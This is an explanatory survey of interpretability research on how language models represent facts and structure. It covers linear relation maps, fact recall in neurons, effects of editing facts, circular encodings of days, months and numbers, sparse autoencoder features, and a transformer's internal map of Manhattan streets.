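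Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, covering facts, common sense, grammar and social bias. Faithfulness exceeded 60 per cent for almost half of them. The map beat random guessing on every relation, but did badly on some. For the relation between companies and their chief executives, neither this map nor any of the simpler ones reached 6 per cent faithfulness, although the model, GPT-J, named 69 chief executives correctly. They infer that the model uses a more complicated, non-linear method for such relations.

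One of the simpler maps only added a fixed vector to s, the method used to find capitals with word2vec, and it did poorly. So even when a language model's link between two concepts is linear, describing it usually takes a matrix rather than just adding a fixed vector.

A good approximation only describes the model's behaviour, so Hernandez and colleagues tested theirs by intervening on the model. They used the map in reverse to calculate what change in the subject's vector should produce a different answer. When they made that change, the model often gave that answer. Researchers are still studying why some relations are linear and others aren't, and *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) is about predicting which ones will be.

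### Looking for facts in single neurons

Geva and colleagues' account does not explain how the early layers turn a name into facts. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind tried to explain this neuron by neuron for one narrow task, recalling which sport an athlete plays. They isolated the part of a trained language model that does this. Five MLP layers receive the sum of the vectors for the name's tokens and produce a vector from which a linear probe can read the sport. On a filtered set of athletes, these layers gave the right sport 86 per cent of the time.

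The layers had to do more than add up clues from the separate names, because "Michael" and "Jordan" each belong to many people and only the combination identifies the basketball player. Nanda and colleagues found that the facts about one athlete were spread over many neurons, and that each neuron contributed to facts about many athletes. The simplest explanation, a neuron that responds to the two names together and adds "basketball" to the vector, was therefore wrong. They ruled out several simple hypotheses, but judged that they had mostly failed at the ambitious version of their goal.

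The difficulty may come from the task as much as from the tools. A model that links Dallas to Austin can go through a meaningful middle step, Texas, which researchers can look for and replace. The name Michael Jordan doesn't imply basketball, so the layers that link the two work like a lookup table, which needs no meaningful middle step. A complete explanation of what the neurons do might be no shorter than the list of athletes and their sports.

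In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) say the mechanisms of fact storage are still unclear. They constructed MLP layers that store a chosen list of facts. This shows one way to store facts, but a trained model may use another.

### When changing one fact disturbs others

Researchers can change a single fact in a model by editing its weights, but a successful edit doesn't show that the fact was stored in those weights. Bau Lab's *Factual Association* describes experiments in which researchers traced which layers mattered for recalling a fact, then changed the fact by editing weights elsewhere. Edits to one place can also be incomplete or have unintended effects.

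Nishi and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, studied the unwanted changes in a setting where they knew every fact. They trained transformers from scratch on facts about which invented entities were next to each other in rings. The networks' vectors for the entities formed rings too. Editing one fact distorted the ring, and the network made more mistakes about entities that weren't part of the edit. The damage was greater when the edit was meant to move an entity further round the ring. Nishi and colleagues saw similar effects in pretrained language models.

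The damage is evidence that the networks used the ring, or something closely tied to it, to answer. In a lookup table over arbitrary vectors, changing one entry should not affect the rest. The result fits Noroozizadeh and colleagues' suggestion that geometric memory would make single facts harder to edit. But an edit changes weights as well as vectors, so damage elsewhere could have caused both the distorted ring and the mistakes.

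### Moving a day around the circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in separate circles. They grouped the directions of sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity and searched the groups for patterns that don't split into independent single directions, without looking for days or months in particular.

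To see whether models use the circles, researchers asked them questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". The table shows how many each model got right.

| Model | Days | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does no better than guessing, which would give about 7 and 12 correct answers, so having the structure is not enough to do the task.

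For the two larger models, Engels and colleagues located the plane in which a day α, numbered from 0 to 6, lies near the point

( cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7) )

Researchers moved Mistral's starting day to another day's point in the plane where the days form a circle. They set everything outside the plane to its average, so that only the plane still identified the day. In the early layers, the answer shifted to match the new day almost as strongly as when they replaced the whole vector. The effect faded after the model had copied the day to the end of the sentence, around layers 15 to 17. They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and found that the angle determined which day Mistral gave as its answer.

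The circle that the sparse autoencoder found worked nearly as well as one fitted to known days. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's score exceeded the old one's by an average of 2.01 with the autoencoder's circle and 2.58 with the fitted one, which correspond to the new answer being about 7 and 13 times as probable as the old one. When Engels and colleagues applied both circles at layer 6 instead, the autoencoder's circle still worked, but the fitted one no longer had an effect. A probe can therefore fit one layer closely without finding what the model carries from layer to layer.

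These tests show that the models read the starting day from the plane of the circle, but not how they add two days to it. A model could rotate the circle by two sevenths of a full turn, as small networks trained only on this kind of arithmetic do, or it could read off "Monday" and add the two days in some other way.

### Six months after August is fourteen

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. The model uses the same mechanism for days, hours and plain sums.

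Researchers searched for the directions that carry the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer. The search adjusts a small set of directions until swapping the values along them between two prompts changes the output as expected. At the end of the sentence, the starting month and the number to add were separately available until layer 18 of 32, where the answer emerged. The model's representations of the months formed a circle at the word "August", but no circle for the answer appeared at the end of the sentence until layers 22 to 25, after the model had already combined its inputs.

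The search looks for directions that work, so its success is weaker evidence than success on a test it wasn't designed for. Feucht and colleagues copied numbers between tasks. When they copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, the model answered 14. Copying in this second direction produced the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60 per cent of cases, and never produced a month. The model also distinguished 9 from 21, although both lead to September. For questions about months that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, copying still revealed the right sum in 63 per cent of cases, so many of its mistakes come from converting the sum into a month.

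The model does use circles for the addition, but they belong to numbers. The vector for a sum n contains its position on several circles at once, with periods T of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On each, the position depends only on the remainder when n is divided by T:

| Sum | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 20 | T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 14 | 14 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
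| 24 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| 114 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 14 | 14 |

The small circles separate neighbours such as 14 and 15, which are almost in the same place on the largest circle. All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. This probably explains the answers that were too large by 100. No circle has a period of 7 or 12, as one would if the model added in days or months.

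Feucht and colleagues traced much of the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons in that layer's MLP. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on plain sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero cut it only to 86 per cent. Each neuron works on a circle with one period, and several neurons together indicate the right position on it. Nanda and colleagues could not explain in this way how a model links athletes to their sports, perhaps because those links, unlike addition, don't follow a rule.

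The researchers also steered the model by moving its position on the number circles, using probes fitted only to plain sums. This changed its answers about months, days and hours. The intervention had to be ten times the normal strength, so the circles may be only part of what the later layers respond to. The study covers one model and only addition questions, and it doesn't explain how the model turns a sum of 14 into February.

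The results are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues, who changed the month before the model did the addition. The model uses the circle of months to store which month the question is about, and it reads the month from there. But the circle's link from December back to January plays no visible part in the arithmetic.

### Circles in pieces

Sparse autoencoders found the circles but describe them awkwardly. Suppose the twelve months lie evenly on a circle. Four directions (right, up, left and down) are enough to represent every month, but eight of the months need two directions each. With twelve directions, one for each month, every month needs only one. The penalty on active features therefore favours twelve separate features, which don't record that the months form a circle.

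In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) asked whether trained autoencoders capture or tile manifolds, which here are curved shapes such as circles. An autoencoder captures a manifold if the same few features build every point on it, and tiles it if different features cover different parts. The researchers trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and examined shapes for days, years, colours, temperatures and other concepts.

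None of the autoencoder types captured the shapes compactly. They needed far more features than a shape has dimensions, and the features overlapped. Among the features for calendar years, for example, some responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade. Bhalla and colleagues call this mixture of sharing and tiling "dilution". In tests on 48 artificial shapes, the autoencoders did capture the shapes, but only when the number of active features was neither too high nor too low.

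The features together still reproduce the vectors, so the shape is preserved, but recovering it requires working out which features belong together. Cosine similarity between their directions, which Engels and colleagues had relied on, did this badly. Looking at which features tend to be active together and which exclude each other worked better. It also revealed a shape nobody had been looking for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

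These shapes affect the models' answers. When Bhalla and colleagues moved a vector gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" vectors to the centre of the "Thursday" ones, the probabilities of the answers changed smoothly. Pushing a vector along a single feature can take it off the shape, which may be why such interventions often fail. The features in the Dallas study come from a similar tool, so the "Texas" group might also be part of a larger arrangement of states that the method doesn't reveal. Nobody has tested this, but the swap from Texas to California works whether or not such an arrangement exists.

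### A map of Manhattan

A network trained on routes through Manhattan shows the clearest contrast between links that can be read from a model and links the model uses. Each route gives the starting point, the destination and a series of moves such as "N" or "SW", and the network predicts the next move. Vafa and colleagues trained it in 2024 and tried to reconstruct its map from the routes it produced. The map looked so tangled that they concluded the network was far from having learned the real streets.

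Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the version trained on random walks. For each of about 4,500 Manhattan intersections, they averaged the network's vectors over all visits to it. A linear probe on these averages predicted the latitude and longitude of intersections not used to train it, with an R squared of 0.988. This map is much more precise than any read out of Llama-2. On an untrained copy of the network, the same probe reached 0.534 for latitude. Routes through neighbouring intersections tend to share starting points and destinations, which probably makes their average vectors similar even with random weights.

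Beckmann and colleagues show that the network uses two signals other than this layout, but they say they have not shown that it uses the layout itself.

One of the network's representations is a compass, which encodes the direction from the current intersection to the destination as an angle on a circle. When researchers set the compass to a chosen direction, the network followed it over the next 12 moves, with a typical error of 18 degrees. After they removed the compass, the network still made legal moves but could seldom reach distant destinations.

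The other is the identity of the current intersection. The researchers subtracted the vector for the taxi's true position and added the vector for another intersection near the destination. In 93 per cent of 200 cases, the network then chose the move that would reach the destination from the new position, compared with 8 per cent for random intersections. Directions taken from a linear probe worked less well for changing the position, succeeding in at most 59 per cent of these tests, even though they identified it almost as accurately as the averages did (98.1 against 99.7 per cent of the time).

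The network could use all this without latitude and longitude. It needs information about which moves are legal at an intersection, which intersection comes next and which way the destination lies, and its vectors reflect these needs. In 91 per cent of cases, an intersection's vector was closest to the average vector of intersections with the same legal moves. Closeness on the map mattered less, so two corners at opposite ends of Manhattan can be linked if a taxi can make the same turns at both.

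An accurate map also didn't guarantee legal routes. In a test with destinations much further away than in training, the network made an illegal move in 8.5 per cent of its routes, although a probe could still read the taxi's position 99 per cent of the time. Beckmann and colleagues traced most of these errors to interference. On long routes, the signal for the true position weakened, and signals for other intersections, which share the same space, pushed the network towards moves that were illegal at the taxi's actual position. Strengthening the true signal after every move raised the share of fully legal routes from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. The tangled map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed therefore reflected these errors, while the network's own map was nearly perfect.
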